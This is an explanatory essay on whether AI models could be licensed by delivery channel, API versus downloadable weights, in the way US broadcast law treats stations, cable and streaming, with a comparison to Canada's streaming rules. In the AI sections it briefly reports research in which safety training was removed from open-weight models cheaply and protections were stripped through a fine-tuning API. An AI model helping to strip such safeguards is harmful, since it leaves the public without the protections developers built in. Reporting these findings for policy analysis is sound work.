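# Can broadcast-style licensing by delivery channel govern AI models? APIs, downloadable weights and the lessons of broadcast law

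## The question, and how AI models reach their users

Under licensing by delivery channel, whether someone needs official permission depends on how their product reaches the public. The best-known case is broadcasting. In the United States, a station needs a license to send a program over the air, but a cable channel carrying the same program does not. AI companies also deliver their products in more than one way. Some keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests through an application programming interface, or API. Others publish the model itself as files that anyone may download. Could lawmakers regulate AI as they have often regulated broadcasting, with one set of duties for companies that offer a model through an API and another for companies that release it for download?

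### Licenses and triggers

Suppose a cook sells the same soup from a restaurant and from a van, and the city requires a license to sell food from a vehicle. A license is official permission that she must get before she starts. The city may refuse it, set conditions such as where the van may park, and revoke it if she breaks them. Registration is weaker, because the cook may open once she has put her name and address on a list. Notification is weaker still, because she only tells the city what she is doing.

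The trigger of a legal duty is the fact that makes the duty apply. For the van, the trigger is selling from a vehicle. This is a channel-based trigger because it depends on how the soup reaches the customer, regardless of what the soup contains. A rule for everyone who sells raw oysters, indoors or outdoors, would instead be triggered by the product.

AI law can tie a duty to the delivery channel, such as one that begins when a developer publishes a model for download. It can also tie a duty to the amount of training, whatever the channel. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the second approach. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

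Officials can easily check a channel-based licensing trigger, such as whether food is sold from a van. But bad soup is just as unsafe when a restaurant sells it, so the trigger works well only if the channel is related to the harm. For AI models, that depends on what physically happens when somebody uses one.

### A request and a download

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. To produce text, software turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Some models have a trillion weights.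 At one byte per weight, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk but not in the working memory of an ordinary computer.

With API access, the weights stay on the provider's machines and the customer receives only the model's output. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison published a working example on October 23, 2026, the day the Chinese company Moonshot put that model on its API. The command he ran from his own computer contained the address of Moonshot's server, a key to identify his account, the name of the model, a setting for how much it should reason, and a request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. A server that receives such a request checks the key, and the provider may screen the text for prohibited uses at this point. The model then runs on the provider's chips, the server returns the output, and the provider bills the account,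 in Moonshot's case at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Moonshot released the weights on November 4, the deadline it had promised to meet (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Since then, anyone has been able to download the files, run the model on their own or rented machines, and type in the same request about the pelican. They need no key, and Moonshot neither bills them nor records the request. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose), compress it, merge it with another model and pass the result on. As Toh and Jain point out, they can do all of this without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge.

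For twelve days, Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only from a server. After that, it was also available as a download. A rule triggered by delivery channel could have treated the model differently before and after November 4, even though its capabilities had not changed.

People who download a model's files may not be able to use them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that the risk of misuse of these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This barrier protects any given level of ability only for a while. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models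 by a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data. Some also attach terms of use. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive "license", which is a private agreement between the company and its users, unlike a broadcaster's license, which a government grants.

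### Between the server and the open download

Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels, adapted from earlier work by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Who can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: they cannot interact with the model | The developer |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chatbot on a phone | The developer |
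| API access to the model | Send requests from their own code and build the model into other products | The developer |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model to their own needs | The developer |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Anyone |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Download the training code and data as well, subject to license terms | Anyone |
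| Fully open | Download, use, modify and share all of it without restriction | Anyone |

The sharpest break in this table is between fine-tuning through an API and open weights, because open weights leave the developer's control. Companies release models on both sides of this break. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Meta published Llama's weights through 2025 but then offered its 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and an API. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction, releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 while keeping its flagship models closed. A rule based on delivery channel would therefore classify products, but would separate companies only loosely.

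Fine-tuning through an API gives customers some of the control they would have over a downloaded model. They upload examples, and the provider trains an adjusted version of the model and runs it on its own servers. This can weaken the model's safeguards even though the customer has no access to the weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning API to remove protections its developer had trained into it. The provider still has a chance to notice such an attack and shut down the altered version.

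Once a developer has published a model's weights, any third-party host with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it. The customer sends requests and receives outputs just as with a closed model, but the host may have had no part in making it. The developer may also sell access itself. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud, according to Xu and colleagues. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and did not use the developers' own services for either. An "API model" is therefore not necessarily a "closed model", and a statute that treats the terms as equivalent will miss everyone who uses an open-weight model through another company's server.

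Some providers vet their users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, to trusted defenders who used it to find flaws in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 at first, letting only selected security partners use it in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai then published the weights, after which vetting could no longer prevent anyone from using the model.

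A developer can also vet people before letting them download a model's files. Toh and Jain propose such gated downloads for some models below the frontier, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. Vetting gives less control over a download than over a hosted model, where the host can turn a customer away at any request. Once someone has the files, the developer has to rely on their promise not to share them.

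Finally, a model can run on the user's own phone or laptop. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since sensitive data can stay on the premises and the model works without an internet connection. But a manufacturer can also build a model into a device's software without offering the weights to anybody, an arrangement that neither "API" nor "download" describes well. Copies sit on many machines, although the developer never released the model in the usual sense. The manufacturer may be able to replace the model in a software update but cannot monitor how people use it offline.

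### What a host can do, and what ends with a download

The practical case for treating the channels differently is based on the powers of whoever runs the model. Toh and Jain list these powers, and AISI gives an overlapping list.

| Power | While the provider hosts the model | For a copy that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Log use | The provider can record requests, spot unusual activity and investigate abuse | Ends: the developer sees nothing |
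| Limit use | The provider can cap the number of requests and filter inputs and outputs | Ends: the holder can run the model without caps or filters |
| Suspend accounts | The provider can cut off a customer | Ends: the holder needs no account |
| Update safeguards | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdraw the model | The provider can switch it off | The developer can take down the official files, but existing copies keep working |

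Safeguards built into the weights remain in the model when users download it. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it is cheap to undo. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses that developers add after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

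Some control over an open-weight model remains, because the powers in the table belong to whoever operates the machine. A third-party host can log requests and suspend accounts just as a developer can, but only for its own customers, who are free to switch hosts or download the weights themselves. Even with closed models, Tse and colleagues note, API providers have only a narrow view of what their customers eventually do with the outputs. Closed weights can also be stolen, which would put a model in strangers' hands without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

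Many users want developers to lose this control. AISI says the benefits of open weights include that no data returns to the developer and that the developer cannot alter or retire a model that someone depends on. But the developer also cannot monitor anyone who runs their own copy, whether a hospital or a criminal.

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterward. This matters for licensing because the power to revoke is much of what separates a license from a registration. If a government revokes permission to host a model, the provider can shut it off the same day, but revoking permission to distribute a model doesn't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded. Licensing for downloadable models therefore has to take effect almost entirely before release.

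### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much the choice of channel matters also depends on how capable the models in each channel are. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best hosted ones. If they were years behind, rules for hosted models would cover nearly everything at the frontier.

Raschka measured the lag on December 3, 2026, by taking each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released, and it grew by a day each day after that. The method also leaves out unreleased models, so open-weight models may be further behind the best models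 inside the laboratories. Still, the result for Kimi is close to Epoch AI's finding in May 2026, based on a different index, that the leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was level on Epoch's index of cyber ability with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview from April. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

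AISI had earlier estimated that an older pair of models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts less weight on the network result, which comes from a smaller set of tests. In its 2025 evaluations, the gap was six to ten months.

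AISI treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The interval also limits what lawmakers can achieve by regulating only hosted models. If the recent pace holds, people could download a model that matches a new level of ability three to seven months after a hosted model reaches it, and the rules would not cover the downloaded model.

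## The United States: stations need a license, cable channels do not

American television has had a similar gap for decades. Congress wrote the broadcast licensing law to manage radio frequencies, so it does not cover cable channels or streaming services, which can reach viewers without a broadcast frequency.

### What the license covers

The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and gave it control of broadcast licensing. Section 301 of the Act, in the U.S. Code (2020), requires a federal license to transmit by radio, which includes television signals. The license gives its holder the use of a frequency for a limited time "but not the ownership thereof". The U.S. Code limits each broadcasting license to eight years, and the FCC may renew it for up to eight more if it finds that renewal would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

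The FCC licenses individual television stations, including 1,390 full-power commercial stations as of June 2026. ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC do not need a license to assemble a national schedule, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Broadcast TV Networks and Affiliates* (2026). They send their programs by satellite to local stations, which broadcast them to homes. Networks hold licenses only for the stations they own, but the FCC also influences them through the stations they don't own. For example, it forbids stations to sign contracts that would prevent them from rejecting a network's programs.

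The public-interest standard is broad. The FCC interprets it as requiring stations to air programming that responds to the needs and problems of their communities. The Congressional Research Service lists more specific rules in *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025). Stations may not air indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. or deliberately falsify news reports about significant events. They must disclose when someone has paid for material to appear in a program. If they give airtime to a candidate for office, they must usually offer the candidate's rivals an equal opportunity.

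Section 326 of the Act forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. The Supreme Court has read this to mean that the agency may not inspect a program before it airs, but may consider past programs when it decides whether a station has served the public interest. A program could therefore count against a station when its license comes up for renewal.

The FCC can fine a station for willful or repeated violations. It can also revoke the license, decline to renew it, or refuse to let the owner transfer it to a buyer. It rarely takes a license away, but a station that loses one can no longer broadcast.

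### Why the Supreme Court treats broadcasting differently

In 1926 a court and the Attorney General concluded that the government had no power to assign frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, using whatever frequencies they liked. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." In that case, the networks challenged FCC rules on their contracts with stations, and the Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that because there was not room for everyone to broadcast, the government had to choose among applicants and could consider more than their engineering.

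*Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) extended this spectrum-scarcity argument to what stations broadcast. A Pennsylvania radio station had aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Court upheld that order and the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. Because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the Court reasoned that a licensee had no constitutional right to keep everyone else's opinions off its frequency.

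In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Court added an argument for regulating broadcasts that would apply even if frequencies were unlimited. At two in the afternoon, a New York radio station had played George Carlin's monologue about words that nobody may say on the air, and a man who heard it with his young son complained. The FCC placed its ruling in the station's license file, where it could count against the station if more complaints came in, but did not impose a fine. The Court upheld the ruling because broadcasts reach people in their homes, often without warning, and because even children too young to read can hear them.

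In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local stations. The government defended the law on the same grounds as broadcast rules, but the Court refused to apply the lenient standard it used for broadcasting. Cable had no comparable limit on the number of channels, and two cable channels do not interfere with each other. However, a company that controls the wire into a home can shut out other programmers, and the Court let the government address that problem as long as its rules did not favor particular content or burden much more speech than necessary. It upheld the carriage law in 1997 by five votes to four.

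In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court considered whether the *Pacifica* argument applied to cable. Sound and pictures from sexually explicit channels sometimes leaked to households that had not subscribed. Congress had required cable companies to block the channels completely or confine them to hours when children were unlikely to be watching, and most chose the second. The Court struck down the law, again by five to four, because the government could protect children without keeping the programs from willing adults. Cable companies, unlike broadcasters, can block a channel for any household that asks.

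In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court gave the internet full First Amendment protection and struck down criminal penalties for making indecent material available to minors online. The justices found that the internet offered almost unlimited room for speakers, that users seldom came across explicit material by accident, and that the government had never supervised the internet as it had broadcasting.

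The law thus treats these channels differently based on whether one speaker crowds out another, whether a household can block what it does not want, and who controls the connection. These facts can change, and critics of broadcast licensing argue that some of them never justified control over programs.

### Objections to the scarcity argument

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic objection to the scarcity argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Nearly everything people use is scarce, including land and paper, and people usually allocate it by price. Interference is a real problem, but Coase argued that the government could prevent it without judging anyone's programs, by defining rights to frequencies and letting people buy and sell them, much as it does with land. Judge Robert Bork likewise wrote in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1986)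 that newsprint, ink and delivery trucks are scarce too, yet this does not entitle the government to supervise newspapers. Congress adopted part of Coase's proposal in 1993, when it authorized the FCC to auction frequencies for services such as mobile phones.

Defenders of licensing reply that it is a bargain. The government gave many stations valuable frequencies for free and keeps competitors off them, and it asks for public service in return. This is a better argument than scarcity alone, because a newspaper does not need the government to stop others from publishing. But many of today's owners bought their stations at market prices, so the owner who now owes the service is often not the one who got the frequency for free.

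Other critics say that frequencies are no longer so scarce. A digital station can transmit several streams of programs at once. When the Miami station WPLG left ABC in 2025, another local station, WSVN, put ABC on one of its extra streams. Viewers also have many sources of video that do not use broadcast frequencies. The FCC relied on the growing number of outlets when it abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987.

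The Supreme Court acknowledged such criticism in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), but said it would not reconsider its approach without a signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had changed enough. In 2009 Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* could survive. The Court has not overruled either, and the FCC still relies on the scarcity argument. In a January 2026 notice, the FCC defended its rules on political candidates by saying that stations have access to "a valuable public resource (namely, spectrum)".

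### Cable has rules of its own

Cable channels need no license, but the companies that run the cables have long been subject to both local and federal rules.

Cable began in the late 1940s as a way to bring broadcasts to towns with poor reception. An operator put up a tall antenna and ran wires from it to people's homes. The 1934 Act did not mention such systems, and in 1959 the FCC concluded that it had no general power over them. It changed its mind as cable spread, and by 1966 it was regulating all cable systems, largely to stop them from drawing viewers away from local stations. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed this regulation as far as it was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibility for broadcasting. The FCC could therefore regulate cable without a new statute, provided that it did so to protect broadcasting.

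In 1979 the Court limited that power when it struck down FCC rules that made cable operators set aside channels for public use. Congress had not authorized the agency to impose them. Under a cable law Congress passed in 1984, an operator generally needs a franchise, which works much like a license, from a city, county or state. The franchising authority can attach conditions, such as providing channels for schools and local government and paying a fee of up to 5 percent of the operator's cable revenue. The justification is that the operator runs its wires along public streets. Companies like CNN and ESPN, which only supply channels to the operator, do not need a franchise.

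Congress added carriage duties for cable operators in 1992. A local commercial station can either require cable operators to carry it without payment or negotiate a fee and withhold its signal if they do not agree. A large cable system may have to devote up to a third of its channels to stations that demand carriage. Negotiated fees have become a major source of income for stations, even though the number of households with cable or satellite service fell from 104 million in 2010 to 45 million in 2025.

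### One interview, three routes

On September 10, 2026, the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel interviewed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Kimmel's show normally airs on ABC, but he put this interview only on YouTube. The Texas Tribune reported that month that he told viewers he wanted to spare ABC's local stations, especially those in Texas, from trouble with the FCC.

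If an ABC station in Dallas had aired the interview, it would first have had to decide whether the interview was a "bona fide news interview", a category Congress exempted from the equal-opportunities rule in 1959. In 2006 FCC staff granted this exemption to Jay Leno's interviews on *The Tonight Show*, and other talk shows assumed the decision covered them too. In its January 2026 notice, the FCC rejected that assumption and wrote that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez objected that the notice had changed no rule (Gomez, 2026, *Gomez on Latest FCC Effort to Pressure Broadcasters and Chill Speech*).

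Without the exemption, the Dallas station would have had to record Talarico's free appearance in a public file. If his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, or any other legally qualified candidate in the race had then asked for an equal opportunity, the station would have had to offer that candidate comparable time with a similar potential audience.

If Kimmel's show had been on a cable channel, the channel would not have had to give Paxton airtime. The FCC confirmed in its notice that these rules do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution, although a separate rule covers programs that a cable operator controls. Kimmel also did not have to give Paxton time on YouTube.

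| | Broadcast station | Cable channel | Streaming service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | FCC license for up to eight years | None for the channel; the cable operator needs a franchise | None |
| Interview with a candidate | Equal opportunities for rivals, unless a news exemption applies | No such duty for the channel | No such duty |
| Indecent language | Illegal from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., so usually not a problem for a late-night show | No equivalent ban | No equivalent ban |
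| Captions for deaf viewers | Generally required | Generally required | Required for programs that have aired on US television with captions |
| Gravest FCC sanction | Loss of the license | No license to lose | No license to lose |

Someone who watches the Dallas station on cable is still watching a licensed broadcaster, so the first column applies to the station's programs. The law classifies a program by the station that airs it, though many viewers would not notice the difference between a broadcast station and a cable channel.

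The rule did not stop people from seeing the interview, which drew more than 2.2 million views in its first 12 hours on YouTube. In February, Stephen Colbert, then the host of a late-night show on CBS, had posted his own interview with Talarico online. It drew more than six million views within days, according to Axios' *Colbert's YouTube post exposes flaw in TV rules* (2026). Colbert said that CBS had barred him from airing it. CBS denied this and told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it had only warned the show that a broadcast could entitle two other candidates to airtime. On either account, concern about the rule for stations led the show to put the interview online, where no such rule applied.

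### How a license becomes leverage

The FCC does not license Kimmel or the ABC network, but it can put pressure on both through the stations. In September 2025 ABC briefly suspended Kimmel after the FCC threatened the network over a joke about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. When the show returned on September 23, the station owners Nexstar and Sinclair replaced it with other programs in 60 local markets. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 24 percent of American television households could not watch it live on their local ABC station. ABC made the episode available the next day on its streaming service, Hulu.

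A station has a legal right to reject a network's program, so the replacements alone do not prove that the government coerced the stations. Nexstar denied speaking to the FCC before it first dropped the show. But the company was asking the FCC to approve its purchase of a rival, Tegna, and could not complete the deal without the agency's consent to transfer the licenses.

The pressure later became more direct. On April 27, 2026, President Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over remarks about Trump and the first lady, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The next day, the FCC (2026) ordered all eight of ABC's own stations to apply for renewal within 30 days. The FCC (2026) later acknowledged that none of their licenses was due for renewal until 2028 at the earliest. The agency said it was investigating possible discrimination in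 the company's employment practices, and cited a rule that allows early renewal when it is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation".

ABC's New York station, WABC-TV, applied under protest. In its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* (2026), the station argued that the FCC could have obtained the same information by other means and had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades. But the agency had sent a similar demand to Bridge News one day before it wrote to ABC, and Bridge News then applied to renew 83 licenses (FCC, 2026). WABC-TV also made a narrower claim, that the FCC had never before demanded early renewals from a group of stations that shared an owner with a network.

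ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August. On November 25 Loren AliKhan, a federal district judge in Washington, issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the review. She found that the FCC had probably retaliated against ABC for its speech, and counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the network to lose its licenses. The FCC argued that the lawsuit was premature because it had not yet refused to renew any licenses. AliKhan disagreed, reasoning that the review alone was enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking freely, because losing its licenses would threaten the broadcaster's existence (NPR, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, 2026).

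ABC's lawyers cited the move of the Talarico interview to YouTube as an example of a decision made under this pressure. They also said ABC would not have streamed Trump's July 2026 Oval Office address on its digital news service without pressure from the FCC. These are claims by a party to a lawsuit, but if they are right, the FCC's power over stations affected what the same company did on a channel that needs no license.

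FCC chairman Brendan Carr maintains that the review was about discrimination. He has said the agency will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). As of early December 2026, the injunction is in force and the case is undecided.

The FCC did not have to revoke a license to gain this influence, because it could choose when to start a review and judge the stations by the vague standard of the public interest, and losing a license would have been ruinous. A license with fixed technical conditions would give officials less room to bargain over content. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also narrow the existing license by forbidding the FCC to consider past programs, or certain kinds such as political commentary, when it renews or revokes a license.

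### Why streaming stayed outside

Some streaming services, such as YouTube TV and Sling TV, closely resemble cable because they sell packages of live channels with scheduled programs. The law treats them differently from cable, although the courts and the FCC each came close to putting such services in the same category.

The courts did so in a copyright dispute. The company Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in warehouses. When a subscriber chose a program, Aereo assigned them an antenna, made a personal copy of the broadcast and streamed it over the internet with a delay of a few seconds. Aereo paid the networks nothing. It argued that it was only renting out equipment and that each subscriber was making a private recording.

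The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) by six votes to three. Congress had amended copyright law in 1976 to make cable systems pay for the broadcasts they retransmitted, and the majority thought Aereo was too similar to those systems to be exempt. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia called this "guilt by resemblance". Aereo then asked a district court to treat it fully as a cable system, which would have let it retransmit programs at rates set under the copyright statute. The court refused, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November. The Supreme Court's ruling did not bring internet services under the Communications Act.

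The FCC considered that step in December 2014, under chairman Tom Wheeler. Cable and satellite companies are legally classified as multichannel video programming distributors, which the Act defines as businesses that sell "multiple channels of video programming". The FCC had to decide whether a "channel" was a physical path for signals or a stream of programs. Under the first reading, an internet service qualified only if it also controlled the path. Under the second, a service like Sling TV would qualify whatever technology it used. The FCC proposed the second reading for services that sold several streams of programs at scheduled times. Netflix would not have qualified because its viewers choose when a program starts.

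The proposal would have given streaming services some of the rights and duties of cable companies without requiring them to get a broadcast license. These included the right to demand good-faith negotiations with stations and the duty to obtain a station's consent before retransmitting its signal. Some small services wanted the rights so they could obtain popular programs, while others feared that the duties would make it harder to start a business. The FCC never adopted the proposal.

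In December 2025, station owners revived the question by asking the FCC to let them negotiate for themselves with services such as YouTube TV, as they can with cable companies. Networks now negotiate with these services on behalf of their affiliated stations and pass on part of the money. The networks replied that only Congress could change this. If the FCC tried to do so alone, it would also face a harder test in court than it would have in 2014, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

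Carr complained in a July 2026 newspaper column that networks can now reach the whole country without local stations, through their own streaming services or companies like YouTube TV. But by late August the FCC had not opened any proceeding on streaming services that distribute network programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could amend the Communications Act to give stations the right to negotiate with these services, but it has not. Canada's Parliament, by contrast, brought streaming services under its broadcasting law in 2023.

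## Canada and Germany: streaming brought under broadcasting law

Canada's Parliament needed a smaller legal change to cover streaming than Congress would have, because Canadian broadcasting law had reached beyond the airwaves since 1968. That year, Parliament gave one federal regulator, now called the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), the power to license both stations and cable companies. The CRTC later licensed channels that only cable carried, so the sports channel TSN needed federal permission to operate, while ESPN needed none in the United States.

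In 1991 Canada's Parliament defined broadcasting as sending programs to the public by radio waves "or other means of telecommunication". Anyone who did this needed a license or an exemption from the CRTC, the broadcasting regulator. The definition was broad enough to cover internet video, which barely existed at the time. Canada therefore had to decide how long to keep exempting streaming services, whereas the United States would have had to interpret its law more broadly or rewrite it to cover them.

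### The internet exemption

In 1999 the CRTC concluded that some internet services already counted as broadcasting under the 1991 law, though not those that consisted mostly of text or that users could heavily customize. It then exempted the internet broadcasters from licensing and broadcasters' other duties. According to the CRTC's *Review of broadcasting in new media* (2009), it wanted companies to be free to experiment and expected little effect on television audiences until the internet could carry high-quality video. It said it would reconsider if the internet began to draw too much of the audience away from radio and television.

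By 2009 high-quality online video was available and 48 percent of Canadian households had broadband. The CRTC kept the exemption anyway, largely because nobody had yet found a reliable way to make money from online programs. Broadcasters had asked it to keep the exemption because they feared that Canadian rules would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. They were using the internet to promote their shows and let viewers catch up on missed episodes. The CRTC proposed some lighter duties for exempt services, such as reporting to the agency.

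Netflix began streaming in Canada the following year. In January 2020 a government-appointed panel recommended requiring online services to obtain a license or register, and to help pay for Canadian programs, as the law professor Michael Geist (2020) reported. The government chose registration. Its first bill, C-10, lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. Its second, the Online Streaming Act, became law on April 27, 2023.

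### Broadcasters that need no license

The Act, formally the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Broadcasting Act* (2023), created a distinct class of broadcaster called the "online undertaking", a business that transmits programs to the public over the internet. It also made clear that programs count as broadcasting whether they are scheduled or on demand. A Canadian who watches the same film on a local station, through cable and on Netflix is receiving broadcasting all three times.

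Only Netflix can operate without either a license or an exemption. Whether a service needs a license in Canada therefore still depends on its delivery channel, even though membership in the broadcasting system no longer does.

Parliament made this possible by separating conditions from licenses. The CRTC used to attach conditions to licenses, so it could not impose them on an unlicensed company. Under the 2023 Act, it can set conditions by order for running any broadcasting business, licensed or not, and can require the business to spend money on Canadian programs.

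The Act excludes most of what people post on social media. Somebody who uploads videos to YouTube does not become a broadcaster, and the Act does not apply to the videos unless the CRTC makes a regulation covering them. YouTube itself can still have duties under the Act. The Act also excludes schools, libraries, theaters, and businesses that show videos to customers only as a sideline.

The CRTC began by requiring online services to register. Its *Online Undertakings Registration Regulations, and exemption order regarding those regulations* (2023) gave them until November 28, 2023, to provide basic information about themselves. The duty applies to services that earn more than $10 million a year in Canada (all Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars), according to a government answer to Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2023). The CRTC's *Review of exemption orders and transition from conditions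 of exemption* (2023) added conditions that require online services to supply information and forbid them to give anyone an undue preference.

The larger duty was to help fund Canadian programs, music and local news. In June 2024 the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2024) required streaming services with at least $25 million in annual Canadian revenue to pay 5 percent of that revenue into funds for these purposes. Services affiliated with Canadian broadcasters were exempt from this "base contribution", which the CRTC expected to raise about $200 million a year.

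Some companies and organizations had suggested counting subscribers, monthly users or hours of listening instead. The CRTC chose revenue because it is fairly simple to measure and exists in every business model. It also added up the revenue of all broadcasting businesses under the same owner, so a company could not escape by splitting into several small services.

### Like services, like duties

The main argument for these payments is that companies doing the same job should have the same duties. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB, 2023) applied this argument to films that viewers rent one at a time, either from a cable company that sends them over its own network or from another company that sends them over the internet. The association saw "no rationale" for regulating one service and not the other, and said the CRTC should regulate both or neither. In 2009, when broadcasters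 still saw the internet mainly as an opportunity, they had asked the CRTC not to regulate it.

The CRTC said it wanted to "level the playing field". It was also worried about money, because the funds for Canadian programs depended partly on cable companies, whose revenue was falling. A cable company had to contribute 5 percent of its broadcasting revenue, or $4 a month from a household with an $80 monthly subscription. If that household switched to a $20 streaming service, the service owed nothing while the internet exemption lasted. Under the 2024 decision it would owe $1. A duty that applied only to cable raised less as customers moved to streaming, and extending it would recover part of the loss.

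This reasoning fits the purpose of the Canadian rules better than a distinction based on delivery channel. Canada wants companies that profit from its audience to support Canadian programs, and a streaming service can profit from that audience as much as a cable company. Preventing radio interference would not be a reason to include Netflix.

But deciding which services are alike is harder. Netflix told the CRTC that it already invested in Canada and should not have to pay into funds it could not draw on. Some of the money would go to local news, which Netflix does not produce. The Motion Picture Association-Canada, which represents several large streaming companies, said that a charge that fell mostly on foreign services was discriminatory. The CRTC replied that the owners of the Canadian services it had excluded already contributed through their licensed businesses. The required contributions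 in television and cable ranged from 5 to 45 percent of revenue.

In May 2026 the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026) required Canadian broadcasters to spend 25 percent of revenue and streaming services 15 percent, including the 5 percent that streaming services already owed. The CRTC said contributions should be equitable but need not be equal. Broadcasters had been paying 30 to 45 percent, so the CRTC narrowed the gap partly by lowering the old requirement. Regulators can treat like services alike by relaxing the rules for the older channel as well as by extending them to the newer one.

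### Is registration a license by another name?

When the government introduced the first bill, it stressed that streaming services would not need licenses. Michael Geist (2020), in *The Broadcasting Act Blunder, Day 11*, wrote that this distinction might make little difference. Services would have to register, follow rules on Canadian programming and advertising, and submit to audits, and they could face penalties in the millions of dollars for not complying. He described the conditions the CRTC could impose as "virtually indistinguishable from licensing requirements". The 2023 Act kept the same combination of registration and conditions.

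Geist is right about the conditions. The CRTC planned to write tailored requirements for each large streaming service, much as it would when issuing a license, so a company would have trouble telling from its list of duties alone whether it held one.

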